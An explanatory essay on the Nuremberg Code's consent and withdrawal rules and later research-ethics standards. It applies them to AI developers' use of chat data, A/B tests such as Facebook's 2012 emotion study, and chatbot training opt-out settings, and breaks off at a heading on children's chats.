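# The Nuremberg Code as a Model for Consent in AI Training and AI Experiments

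## What did the Nuremberg Code require, and what did later rules change?

The Nuremberg Code is a list of ten conditions that an experiment on human beings must meet to be permissible. Three American judges set it out in August 1947, in their judgment on 23 German doctors and officials accused of murder and torture in the name of medical research. The first condition requires the subject's voluntary consent, and the ninth gives the subject a way to stop the experiment. The Code became a prototype for later rules on research with people, first in medicine and then in psychology and other fields.

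Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now learn from people on a very large scale, using what people type into chatbots, how users react to different versions of a product, and the work of people paid to test models or label data. The Code is an obvious place to look for a standard of consent, but it is an awkward fit. It was written in response to doctors who froze and infected captives, and it is stricter in some places and weaker in others than it is reputed to be.

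### How the text came about

The Doctors' Trial was the first of twelve cases that the United States brought before its own military tribunals at Nuremberg, after the international trial of the major war criminals. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) reports that the trial involved 23 defendants, all but three of them physicians, 85 witnesses, and 1,471 documents, and ended in 16 convictions, seven of them with death sentences.

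The defence made it difficult for the prosecution to treat the case as plain murder. Several defendants argued that no law separated lawful from unlawful experiments, and that doctors in other countries had done much the same. When Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist and medical historian, testified on medical ethics for the prosecution, defence lawyers asked him about the malaria experiments that American doctors had carried out on prisoners. Leibbrand answered that those were wrong too, because prisoners "were in a forced situation and could not be volunteers". The prosecution's own expert had now condemned American research, and the prosecutors needed to explain what makes a risky experiment permissible.

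Leo Alexander, an American psychiatrist who advised the prosecution, supplied much of the Code. Two days before the trial opened, he gave the chief prosecutor, Telford Taylor, a memorandum with three requirements, the first of which was that the subject take part of his own free will. His second memorandum, of 15 April 1947, had six. It made "legally valid voluntary consent" essential, which meant that the subject was under no duress, was told enough by the experimenter and understood enough. This was an early version of Point 1 of the Code. Andrew Ivy, a physiologist nominated by the American Medical Association, brought a set of principles that the association had adopted in December 1946. Under cross-examination, he conceded that the association had drawn them up for the trial and that he knew of no earlier written principles.

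Who wrote the final text is still somewhat disputed. Taylor credited Harold Sebring, the judge who read that part of the judgment aloud, according to Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 1*, the official record of the case. Ivy and Alexander each later claimed sole authorship. Shuster concludes from the transcript and background papers that they and the judges shared authorship, and the wording supports this. Ivy's principles required results for the good of society "unprocurable by other methods of study", and Point 2 of the Code has nearly the same phrase.

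Ghooi (2011), in *The Nuremberg Code*, makes the harsher charge of plagiarism. In 1931 the German interior ministry issued guidelines on new treatments and human experiments. They required consent based on information the doctor had given beforehand, and they stayed formally in force until 1948. Ghooi compares the two texts, traces six of the Code's ten points to the guidelines and counts Points 4, 5, 9 and 10 as new. The overlap is real, and it makes Ivy's testimony about earlier written principles false. The evidence for copying is weaker. Ghooi writes both that the prosecutors appeared ignorant of the guidelines and that the Code's drafters had surely studied them, but he produces no document showing that they did. Alexander's and Ivy's drafts account for most of the Code's text without that assumption, though either man may have known the German rules.

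The 1931 guidelines declared the "exploitation of social hardship" to carry out new therapies incompatible with medical ethics. The Code has no counterpart to this rule, and its ten points never mention poverty, wages or the need for money. This omission matters more for the question of consent than the parts of the guidelines that the Code did carry over.

### Point 1, clause by clause

Point 1 begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Alexander had written only "essential". The phrase "informed consent" does not appear; it entered American law ten years later, through a California malpractice case. The judges instead defined voluntary consent in one long sentence, in which each clause serves a different purpose.

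The Code first requires the person to have "legal capacity to give consent", and it makes no provision for a parent or guardian to consent on someone's behalf. Read literally, that forbids any experiment on a small child or an unconscious patient. Later rules relaxed this requirement.

The person must also be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice". This is the Code's most important phrase for consent under economic pressure, and also its least clear. Read broadly, it requires that the person's circumstances leave a real choice, whoever or whatever caused them. But the sentence continues with "without the intervention of" a list of wrongs, which suggests a narrower reading in which consent fails only if someone wrongs the subject.

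Leibbrand and Ivy had disagreed at the trial about whether prisoners can volunteer. Leibbrand held that imprisonment itself ruled it out. Ivy testified that prisoners in democratic countries can say yes or no without fear of punishment, and he called the malaria experiments on 800 or more American prisoners "absolutely justified". The defence could use a similar argument. In the closing plea for Siegfried Ruff, who ran an institute for aviation medicine, his lawyer argued that a prisoner can volunteer like anyone else, according to the trial papers at Harvard Law School Library. The judges never had to settle the question, because they found that in every instance on record the experimenters had used people who did not consent.

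Point 1 also requires consent to be free of "any element" of "force, fraud, deceit, duress, overreaching, or other ulterior form of ...". Force and duress cover compulsion and threats, while fraud and deceit cover consent that rests on a false belief. Overreaching is a legal term for taking unfair advantage of a stronger position. The judges defined none of these terms, but the ban on "any element" is severe because it rules out even a little deceit. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants that they were giving another volunteer electric shocks, when the volunteer was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* (Mead Jasperse and Kelly, 2023) lists his work among the notorious cases that came after the Code. His experiments fail Point 1 as written, and so would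 much milder psychology experiments that deceive participants.

The Code next requires that the subject have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" to make an "understanding and enlightened decision". Knowledge alone is not enough, so consent is defective if a researcher provides every relevant fact in a form the subject cannot follow.

The judges specified what the researcher must disclose:

- the "nature, duration, and purpose" of the experiment;
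- the method and means of conducting it;
- "all inconveniences and hazards reasonably to be expected";
- the effects on the subject's "health or person" that may possibly result.

The last item is broader than the one before it, since it includes effects that are merely possible, and "person" covers more than bodily health. The researcher must disclose all of this before accepting "an affirmative decision" by the subject. An affirmative decision is something a person does, so silence does not count, and on this wording neither does an opt-out, where someone uses a person's data unless that person objects.

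Point 1 makes "each individual who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment" responsible for ascertaining "the quality of the consent", a personal duty that "may not be delegated to another with impunity". Both the head of an institute who orders an experiment and the assistant who carries it out have this duty. A signed form does not discharge it, because they must check how good the consent is. The judges emphasised personal responsibility because they had found that the camp experiments came out of coordinated planning at high levels of government, army and party, and the defence had pleaded state orders. If people could have passed the duty up or down such a hierarchy, it would have protected nobody.

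### Leaving: from Point 9 to the Declaration of Helsinki

Point 9 of the Code gives subjects only a conditional right to leave an experiment, although people often credit the Code with a right to leave at any time. During the experiment, the subject "should be at liberty to bring the experiment to an end if he ...". Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of withdrawal*, describe this as much more "restrictive and conditional" than the right that researchers recognise today. Point 9 does not cover a subject who is bored or has come to dislike the purpose of the study.

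There are also reasons to read Point 9 more broadly. The test is subjective, because continuing need only *seem* impossible to the subject. When the judges applied their principles to the evidence, they dropped even this condition and found that no subject had been "at liberty of his own free choice to withdraw from any experiment". Shuster accordingly treats Point 9 as a new right to withdraw, which gave the subject as much authority as the researcher to stop the experiment. Melham and colleagues are right about the wording, but the judges' own usage supports the broader reading, which is the one that prevailed.

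Ivy had meanwhile acknowledged that a right to withdraw may not always exist. He gave the malaria experiments as an example, because once the doctors had infected the prisoners, stopping the experiment would not remove the parasite from their blood.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) widened the right to withdraw. The association, a federation of national doctors' bodies, has amended this statement of principles for medical research many times, most recently in October 2024. Under the current text, researchers must inform each potential participant of the right to refuse or "to withdraw consent to participate at any time without reprisal". Participants therefore don't have to feel that continuing is impossible before they may leave, as Point 9 required. They are also protected from reprisal, which Point 9 did not address. Melham and colleagues explain that this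 protection was needed because many participants are patients, who may fear that their doctor will treat them worse if they drop out. Under the 2024 text, neither refusal nor withdrawal may ever damage the patient's care.

International guidelines of 2002, from a council that represents biomedical scientists, have a slightly different formula. The participant may leave at any time, unpunished, and keeps whatever benefits they would "otherwise be entitled" to. The qualification is easy to miss. It protects what a person already has a claim to, such as medical treatment. It does not protect pay for sessions that the person has yet to complete. (Whether leaving also reaches data that researchers have already collected is a separate problem.)

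The Declaration of Helsinki also requires a research ethics committee, independent of the researcher and sponsor, to approve each study before it begins. Where the participant is "in a dependent relationship" with the researcher, someone outside that relationship must seek the consent. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a practical remedy for unequal power. But under the declaration, consent is no longer absolutely essential. A legal representative can give it for someone who cannot, and a committee may allow research on stored data without consent where obtaining it is impossible or impracticable. Shuster sees the declaration's successive versions as an attempt to let review by peers supplement the subject's consent and even replace it in research that doubles as treatment.

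### Legal standing

No country has enacted the Code as a statute, and when Shuster wrote fifty years after the Code, no major medical association had adopted all of it as its ethical standard either. Immediately after the ten points, the judges themselves wrote that they were concerned with the requirements that are "purely legal in nature", or close enough to law to help them decide on guilt. They did not specify which ones, and did not need to, because the experiments before them violated all ten.

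The Code's central idea did become binding law, through Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that 173 states had joined by 2019. The article bans torture and degrading treatment and adds that no one shall be subjected "without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation". Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020) recount in *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, that the Covenant's drafters considered an exception for compulsory measures in the interest of community health but rejected it for fear of abuse. States may not suspend Article 7 even in a public emergency. "Scientific" is broader than "medical", but because the clause appears beside a ban on torture, it is unclear how mild an experiment it covers.

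Courts have also cited the Code directly. In 1995 a US district judge, Sandra Beckwith, ruled that federal courts may apply it in criminal and civil cases. In *Abdullahi v. Pfizer* (2009), a suit by Nigerian families over a drug trial on children, a US federal appeals court relied on the Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and Article 7 to conclude that customary international law, the rules that states follow from a sense of legal duty, forbids medical experiments without consent. Another US court later followed that ruling in a case about experiments in Guatemala, which began in 1946 and were under way while American prosecutors presented their case at Nuremberg. In those experiments, US government doctors deliberately infected at least 1,308 people with sexually transmitted diseases.

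### Belmont, the Common Rule and the two kinds of pressure

There were other abuses besides Guatemala. Mead Jasperse and Kelly describe how doctors infected hundreds of children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a New York institution for disabled children, between the 1950s and the 1970s. The researchers had the parents' consent, but there is reason to think parents believed signing would move their child up a long waiting list for admission. In Alabama, government-backed researchers followed Black men with untreated syphilis from 1932 and withheld effective treatment, until a newspaper exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a commission to work out the principles behind research ethics.

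The commission responded with the Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commissioners thought that rules like the Code's were often hard to apply and sometimes conflicted, so they started from three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and securing benefit) and justice in who bears the burdens of research. They based the consent requirement on respect for persons and divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

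Most of that restates the Code in better order, but the commissioners loosened the ban on deceit. Researchers may withhold part of the truth if the study requires it, participants face no undisclosed risk that is more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to tell them afterwards where appropriate. Researchers may not withhold information just because disclosing it would be inconvenient, and they must answer participants' direct questions truthfully.

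The commissioners also divided the Code's list of pressures into coercion and undue influence. Coercion is intentionally presenting someone with "an overt threat of harm" to obtain compliance. Undue influence works through an offer of "an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture". An ordinary inducement can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. The commissioners admitted that nobody can state exactly where legitimate persuasion ends.

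Later, nonbinding guidance from HHS extends coercion to "overt or implicit" threats. Its example is an investigator who tells someone that they will lose needed health services unless they take part. The Belmont commissioners had classed almost the same case, a threat to withdraw health services, as *undue influence*, so the boundary between the terms is less firm than it appears from the definitions. For undue influence, HHS gives the example of a professor who offers psychology students extra credit for joining a study. If that is the only way to earn extra credit, the influence is undue, but offering a comparable alternative largely solves the problem. Influence can also be subtle, as when the investigator is the patient's own physician or when everyone else in the class has signed up.

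Neither definition covers someone who accepts an unpleasant, badly paid task because the rent is due, since no one has threatened them and the reward is hardly excessive. Their position is better described as economic dependence, meaning that refusing or leaving would cost them income they cannot easily replace. HHS recognises that money has more influence on people who need it, and the federal rules require additional safeguards for economically disadvantaged subjects. But its main concern about payment is that it may be too high. Acting on that concern alone would tend to mean paying poor people less, which would not make them freer to refuse. The Code's phrase "so situated", read broadly, fits their case better than either modern term.

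In the United States, the binding version of these requirements is the Common Rule, which governs research that many federal departments conduct or support. Its consent section in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires investigators to seek consent in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence", a weaker demand than the Nuremberg judges' exclusion of "any element" of coercion. The rule is stronger than the 1947 text on information. Investigators must begin with a concise account of the key facts, tell people what a reasonable person would want to know and let them discuss it. Consent forms may not make subjects waive their legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. Participants may stop at any time without penalty or loss of benefits to which they are already entitled.

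The largest departure from Nuremberg is the waiver. An institutional review board (IRB), the American form of ethics committee, may waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise and will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. If the research uses identifiable data, the board must also find that anonymous data would not suffice. Subjects should learn about the study afterwards where appropriate. Much low-risk data research proceeds under this waiver. A board cannot waive consent for someone who was asked for broad consent to later use of identifiable data and refused. The rule also does not treat silence as agreement. HHS says that opt-out procedures, which some school researchers use with parents, do not meet the requirement to obtain permission, though a board may waive that requirement.

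### Four practices to compare

Four practices in AI development invite comparison with these rules. Developers train models on users' chats, often by default unless users opt out. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running the model on large amounts of text, which in this case includes those chats. Developers also study users by analysing how they behave with a product or by running A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups different versions and compare how the groups behave. They pay people, commonly through contractors, to write, label and rate material, or to do red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output in order to find its faults. Some employers also use their own staff's work, such as documents, code or recordings of how they do a task, as AI training data.

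## Is a chatbot user a research subject?

Under American law, a chatbot user is usually not a research subject. This depends much more on who funds the work and what the company hopes to learn than on what happens to the user. The Nuremberg judges made no such distinctions, but they also never defined an experiment, because the case before them did not require it. Chatbot use is a harder case because people use the word "experiment" for several different things that AI developers do.

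### The legal definitions

The Common Rule applies only to "research" that involves a "human subject". The official text, *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (Department of Health and Human Services, 2020), defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher either obtains information through "intervention or interaction" with them and then uses it, or obtains, uses or generates "identifiable private information", even without contact. Intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes, so a person can be a human subject even if no researcher touches or speaks to them.

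A developer that gives half its users a more flattering chatbot and compares how long the two groups stay has manipulated the users' environment. If it only wants to know which version to ship, the test counts as quality improvement, which the rule does not treat as research. If it also wants to find out how flattery affects people in general, the same test probably is research, though nothing has changed for the users. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, the legal scholar and bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2018) argues that this makes the rule easy to avoid, because a company can turn virtually any study into quality improvement by writing up its results differently or not publishing them. She expects that imposing the rule on companies would mainly lead them to keep their results private.

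Training a model on chats fits the definition of research even less well. The developer wants a better model, and a model is not knowledge in the rule's sense, even if engineers say it "generalises". A developer that analyses chats to publish findings about how people use AI is much closer to doing research. Whether the people who wrote those chats are human subjects then depends on whether the chats are private and identifiable.

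Meyer doubts that information people knowingly give a company counts as private, because they expect the company to record it. That seems right for purchase records but less so for chats. The definition of private information also covers information that someone provides for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect will not be made public, with a medical record as its example. A person who describes their symptoms to a chatbot gives it quite similar information.

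Information is identifiable if the researcher knows who the person is or could readily find out. Most company data carries a customer or device number in place of a name. Under federal guidance, research on such coded data involves no human subjects, provided the researchers have agreed never to see the key that links numbers to people. This guidance fits chats poorly because people type their names, employers and family troubles into the text, and deleting the account number does not remove these details. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports a related worry that AI is making it easier to re-identify supposedly anonymous data. The report leaves open whether the rule should apply to researchers who use identifiable private information to develop AI.

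### When the rule binds a company

All of this matters only if the rule applies to the company. According to *There Oughta Be a Law* (Meyer, 2020), sixteen federal departments and agencies had signed the current version by October 2019, and it covers research that they conduct or fund. It normally doesn't cover studies that a company pays for itself. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for studies of the products it regulates, whoever pays. A developer could therefore need a review board to test a chatbot as a medical device, but not to test a general assistant.

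Universities mostly apply the Common Rule to all their research on people, regardless of who funds it. In 2011, regulators considered requiring any institution with federal funding for research on people to apply the rule to all its studies. By 2015 they had narrowed the plan to clinical trials, and in 2017 they dropped it. Even the 2011 version would not have covered a company that takes no federal research money.

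In *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science and Internet Industry*, Sedenberg and Hoffmann (2016) attribute the gap to an old division of labour, in which companies studied people to improve products and profits and left the pursuit of general knowledge to others. That division has blurred as technology companies have hired scientists to study human behaviour.

The Code applies to human experiments regardless of who funds the experiment, and it has no exemption for product improvement. Whether it covers chatbot users depends on whether someone is experimenting on them.

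### What "experiment" can mean

The Code assumes that an experiment has a beginning and an end, and that the experimenter knows the subject. The judges could therefore require researchers to disclose the experiment's duration and let the subject stop it. Four things that people loosely call experiments fit these assumptions to very different degrees.

A company that only watches what people do with its product is not experimenting on them in the Code's sense, because it changes nothing for them. The ethical problem, as Meyer says of observational studies generally, is loss of privacy, which can still be serious. In late 2016 the note-taking service Evernote announced that selected employees would read users' notes to check how well its machine learning worked. It promised to pick notes at random and remove names, and users could opt out. After an outcry, it let employees read only the notes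 of people who had opted in. These users demanded that their consent be an affirmative decision, even though nobody had experimented on them.

An A/B test, in which a company gives some users an altered version of its product, comes closest to the kind of experiment the Nuremberg Code describes. It starts and ends on particular dates, and the company knows which accounts received which version. However, the subjects rarely know that they are subjects, and new tests keep replacing the ones that end. Meyer reports that Google ran more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, that a user of Microsoft's search engine Bing was in about fifteen on any given day, and that a Facebook user was in about ten at any time. Such a user can avoid the experiments only by giving up the product.

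When a developer trains a model on a user's data, it alters the model and does nothing further to the user. The user's involvement ends when they send a message, but the developer can keep using what they wrote with no fixed end. The nearest precedent is research on stored blood and tissue, rather than the experiments judged at Nuremberg. Since its 2017 revision, the Common Rule has allowed "broad consent" for identifiable samples and data, which means people agree once to storage and to future studies that nobody has yet designed. The Congressional Research Service explains that they must be told what types of research may follow, which information researchers might use, whether researchers might share it, and what kinds of institution might receive it. Meyer defends this as a real decision by someone who accepts knowing only the kinds of study that may occur. Point 1 of the Nuremberg Code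 requires more, since its disclosures concern one particular experiment.

Living where a new technology is released does not fit the Nuremberg Code's model of an experiment. A chatbot's public release has a start date but no end date and no list of subjects. It also affects people who never use the chatbot, such as a teacher who must now guess whether her students wrote their own essays.

One person can be in all four positions in a single afternoon. The most famous dispute over consent online concerned an altered product.

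### The Facebook study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, the stream of friends' posts on its main page. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University at the time of the study. They wanted to know whether emotions spread through text alone.

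The study consisted of two parallel experiments, one that reduced positive posts and one that reduced negative posts. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Each time an affected user loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out. Each experiment had a control group, for whom Facebook left out a similar proportion of posts at random. Users could still see the missing posts on their friends' pages. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts, which totaled more than 122 million words.

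The effects were tiny. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percent of all the words they wrote, and negative words rose by 0.04 percent. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 percent and positive words rose by 0.06 percent. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The authors concluded that friends' emotions "influence our own moods", but they had measured word use, and someone whose feed is less cheerful may write less cheerfully without feeling any worse.

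The study is remembered mainly for its claim about consent. The paper stated that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which all users agree when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". The policy in force that week did not contain the word "research". It described what Facebook might do with information it received about users, but did not mention altering what they saw in order to study them. Nobody told the users about the experiment afterwards either. Sedenberg and Hoffmann explain that privacy policies are a poor substitute for consent because companies developed them in the 1990s to stave off regulation, and they have little in common with the consent procedures that grew up in research.

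Cornell's role was almost as contentious. Its review board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper, gave a slightly different account in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, writing that the board had exempted the Cornell authors' analysis because the data already existed. Both accounts are somewhat at odds with the paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research.

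In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, defended the decision to publish the study in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). He argued that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not forbid the authors to use Facebook's data. He still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Facebook and Kramer both apologised. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) observes that the reaction had surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

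### Should research rules follow the research?

James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued that companies experimenting on their users should follow the rules for academic research on people. His essay *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) discusses the Facebook study and one by the dating site OkCupid, which told some users they were good matches when its algorithm rated them incompatible. Academics doing similar work would typically have needed informed consent and a review board's approval. He thinks terms of service cannot supply this consent because users cannot decline the experiment and keep using the service. He and a colleague, Leslie Meltzer Henry, also wrote to Maryland's attorney general, alleging that both companies had broken federal law and a state law on human research. Both companies denied wrongdoing,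 according to UM Carey Law's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*

Grimmelmann worried most about "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution hands enough of the work to an unregulated one to escape review. His case here is strong. Cornell researchers helped design an experiment that Cornell's board would ordinarily have had to review, and they avoided review because Facebook ran it. The same could happen whenever university researchers study data that an AI company obtained by altering its chatbot.

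His argument is weaker for ordinary A/B tests. Even if the Common Rule applied to companies, a review board could still waive consent, and Meyer thinks much company research would qualify. Asking Facebook's users to sign a form for every test would be impractical, and explaining a behavioural test beforehand would often spoil it. Extending the rule would therefore give most users the protection of a review board, but very few could choose whether to take part. That protection is worth having, but it doesn't replace the consent the Code requires.

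Meyer's main reply to the critics is that people notice the risk, the uncertainty and the imbalance of power when a company compares A with B, but overlook all three when it simply imposes A on everyone. Meyer (2015) named this the "A/B illusion" in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, an article on the Facebook dispute. Meyer and Chabris (2015) give OkCupid as an example in *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*. From the day it opened, the site had sent people on dates using an algorithm without knowing whether it worked. If the company didn't need consent to use the algorithm, it is unclear why it would need consent to test it.

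Meyer and other colleagues later ran survey experiments in which people often objected to testing two policies against each other but accepted giving either one to everyone untested. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, in *Critical Condition*, found instead that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. They argue that people were angry at OkCupid because of the false match, and would have been just as angry if the site had misled all its users. This disagreement is about public attitudes, so resolving it would not settle whether companies must ask people for consent. But it suggests a useful question about any chatbot test, which is whether users would accept the worst version if everyone got it.

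Meyer's argument is strongest when the company may properly impose either version and does not know which is better. She considers random assignment normally acceptable only if there is no good evidence beforehand that one version is worse for people. She also distinguishes product tests, which may lead to improvements that benefit users, from basic research, in which the subjects bear the risks and the benefits mostly go to others. Some tests serve the company at the users' expense. While at Caesars Entertainment, Gary Loveman put two sets of otherwise identical slot machines on a casino floor, one keeping 5 percent of stakes and the other 7 percent. Players could not tell the difference and lost more on the second set, so the company adopted 7 percent everywhere. Meyer maintains that if a 7 percent rate is ethical, discovering it by experiment does not make it unethical. That is true, but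 a developer could make the same argument for testing which tone keeps lonely users talking longest, and the problem would be the purpose of the test.

Her argument also doesn't justify secrecy. Meyer thinks the content of ordinary terms of service is close to morally irrelevant, because almost nobody reads them. She suggests separate research terms with a short comprehension quiz, and thinks a customer who passes it and signs up has given meaningful consent. But she concedes that this consent might not be voluntary if every major company in a sector demanded the same agreement.

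### Is everyone a subject?

Linnet Taylor defines experiments much more broadly than Grimmelmann does. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, she cites the Nuremberg Code and calls generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". She argues that software companies now release products in "continual beta", so the public is always testing something unfinished. Her evidence of harm includes students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs citing cases that do not exist. Regulators, she argues, leave individuals responsible for using AI safely even though they are the subjects of the experiment. She wants the definition of experimentation to drop the assumption that an experiment affects only a single, visible group.

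Some of her smaller examples fit the Code without any new definition. They include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and a housing scheme that gives families free rent in exchange for living in a permanent marketing experiment. The subjects are known and depend on the people running the test. A refugee who needs the payment system has little "free power of choice", and free rent is a strong inducement to anyone who cannot otherwise afford a home.

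Individual consent does not work for generative AI as a whole. If everyone affected had to agree, a single refusal would block any new technology, and if refusals had no effect, asking would be pointless. A person can decline to use a chatbot but cannot withdraw from a court system in which lawyers use one. The parts of the Code that still apply are the experimenter's duties to weigh the risks against the benefits beforehand and to stop if serious harm becomes likely. Taylor likewise asks authorities to impose accountability and does not propose that the public sign consent forms. She uses the Code as a precedent for having checks at all, and does not apply its ten points to AI. The Congressional Research Service's April 2026 briefing does not mention the Code. It traces the Common Rule to the Belmont Report, and its question about AI concerns only the use of identifiable data.

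Taylor and Meyer make much the same observation, that releasing an untested product is a gamble with people who have not agreed to it. Taylor concludes that authorities should scrutinise releases, while Meyer concludes that companies should run more controlled tests. A developer could do both by testing a new model on people who have agreed to take part before releasing it to everyone else, and the Code could govern that test almost as written.

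## Do users know what they agree to when their chats train a model?

Most users probably do not know what they are agreeing to. Most of the large developers train on chats from personal accounts by default, and users who object have to find a setting and turn it off. Under the wording of Point 1, this cannot be voluntary consent, because the user makes no affirmative decision. Still, developers differ considerably in what they tell users and in what users lose by refusing, and in Europe they can lawfully train on chats without consent.

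### The current settings

Data sharing is on by default on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot have comparable settings. The settings below come from OpenAI's page, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Microsoft's Copilot privacy page, all in versions from the second half of 2026.

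| Developer | Where the user turns training off | How long the company keeps chats | What continues after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Training on conversations the user rates, and on sessions in special-access programmes for sensitive work |
| Anthropic | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve our AI models" | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Use of chats that safety software flags, and of conversations the user rates |
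| Google | Gemini Apps activity, "Keep activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it; three years for chats that human reviewers have seen; 72 hours with the setting off | Training on feedback and the chats around it, human review for safety, and the making of anonymised data |
| Microsoft | Privacy, "Training on conversation activity" | 18 months | Use for other product improvements, advertising, safety and security |

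The exception for feedback is easy to trigger by accident. Suppose a user has turned training off, gets a useless answer about a medical test and clicks the thumbs-down button. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may also train on the whole conversation, which it stores for up to five years, detached from the user's ID. Google collects the complaint and the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any files in them, and keeps what its reviewers have seen for up to three years.

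Users who refuse training can also lose features. At Google, turning off Keep activity disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, the company's mail and document services, and disables the tasks that Gemini carries out in a remote browser. Someone who wants Gemini to search their email therefore has to leave on the setting that also lets Google train on their chats. OpenAI lets users turn off training and keep their chat history, but they have to turn it off separately for voice conversations and the coding tool Codex.

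Microsoft's users face a different problem, because the company has described its opt-out inconsistently. On its privacy page, Microsoft writes that opting out excludes "future conversation activities" from training, but in a December 2025 version of its Copilot FAQ, it promised that opting out covers past, present and future conversations. Someone who read both would not know whether chats from before they opted out could still be used for training.

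Meta says it trains its AI on people's interactions with its AI features, acknowledges that these may include names and other personal details, and describes no way to refuse. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta let only customers in Brazil and Europe opt out, although anyone could keep their chatbot conversations out of future training by deleting them.

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, lets logged-in users choose whether it trains on their content, according to a clause recorded in November 2026 by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. When the social network X first added a setting for training Grok, it turned the setting on by default, according to TechRadar's *X is now using your posts (and more)*. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on openness, gave xAI zero points for making users aware that it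 builds its models with their data.

Unlike consumers, business customers are left out of training by default. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, enterprise and education plans unless the organisation opts in, Anthropic's consumer terms do not cover its commercial services, and Microsoft excludes anyone who signs in to Copilot with a work account.

### What the Stanford study found

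The most careful comparison of these practices is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Stanford. It covers six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) that by one estimate had nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other relevant documents. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected whatever the company showed to new users. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand for what each company collects, keeps, shares and trains on, mostly using categories from California's privacy law. A second team member checked each person's coding.

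King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default, but the evidence is firmer for some than for others. Amazon's written policies don't address the matter, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, that Amazon may review and retain interactions to improve its AI models. Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". Several companies also write only that they "may" or "could" use chats, which the researchers take to mean that they do unless the company rules it out. That is a sensible assumption for a user deciding what to type, but a study of policies cannot establish what data any particular model was trained on.

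The finding most relevant to the Code is that, in nearly every case, companies disclosed practices in secondary documents that they had left out of their main policy. The researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI alone. They found the work challenging as professionals and thought it might be "practically impossible" for consumers. Companies usually email customers when they make substantial changes to the main policy, but not when they revise a secondary page.

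Users may also not realise that people read some of their chats. Google and OpenAI both disclose this and advise users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues cite interviews in which contract workers for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information in users' chats. The reporters identified at least one person from the material. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. OpenAI writes more vaguely in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data.

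### Children's chats

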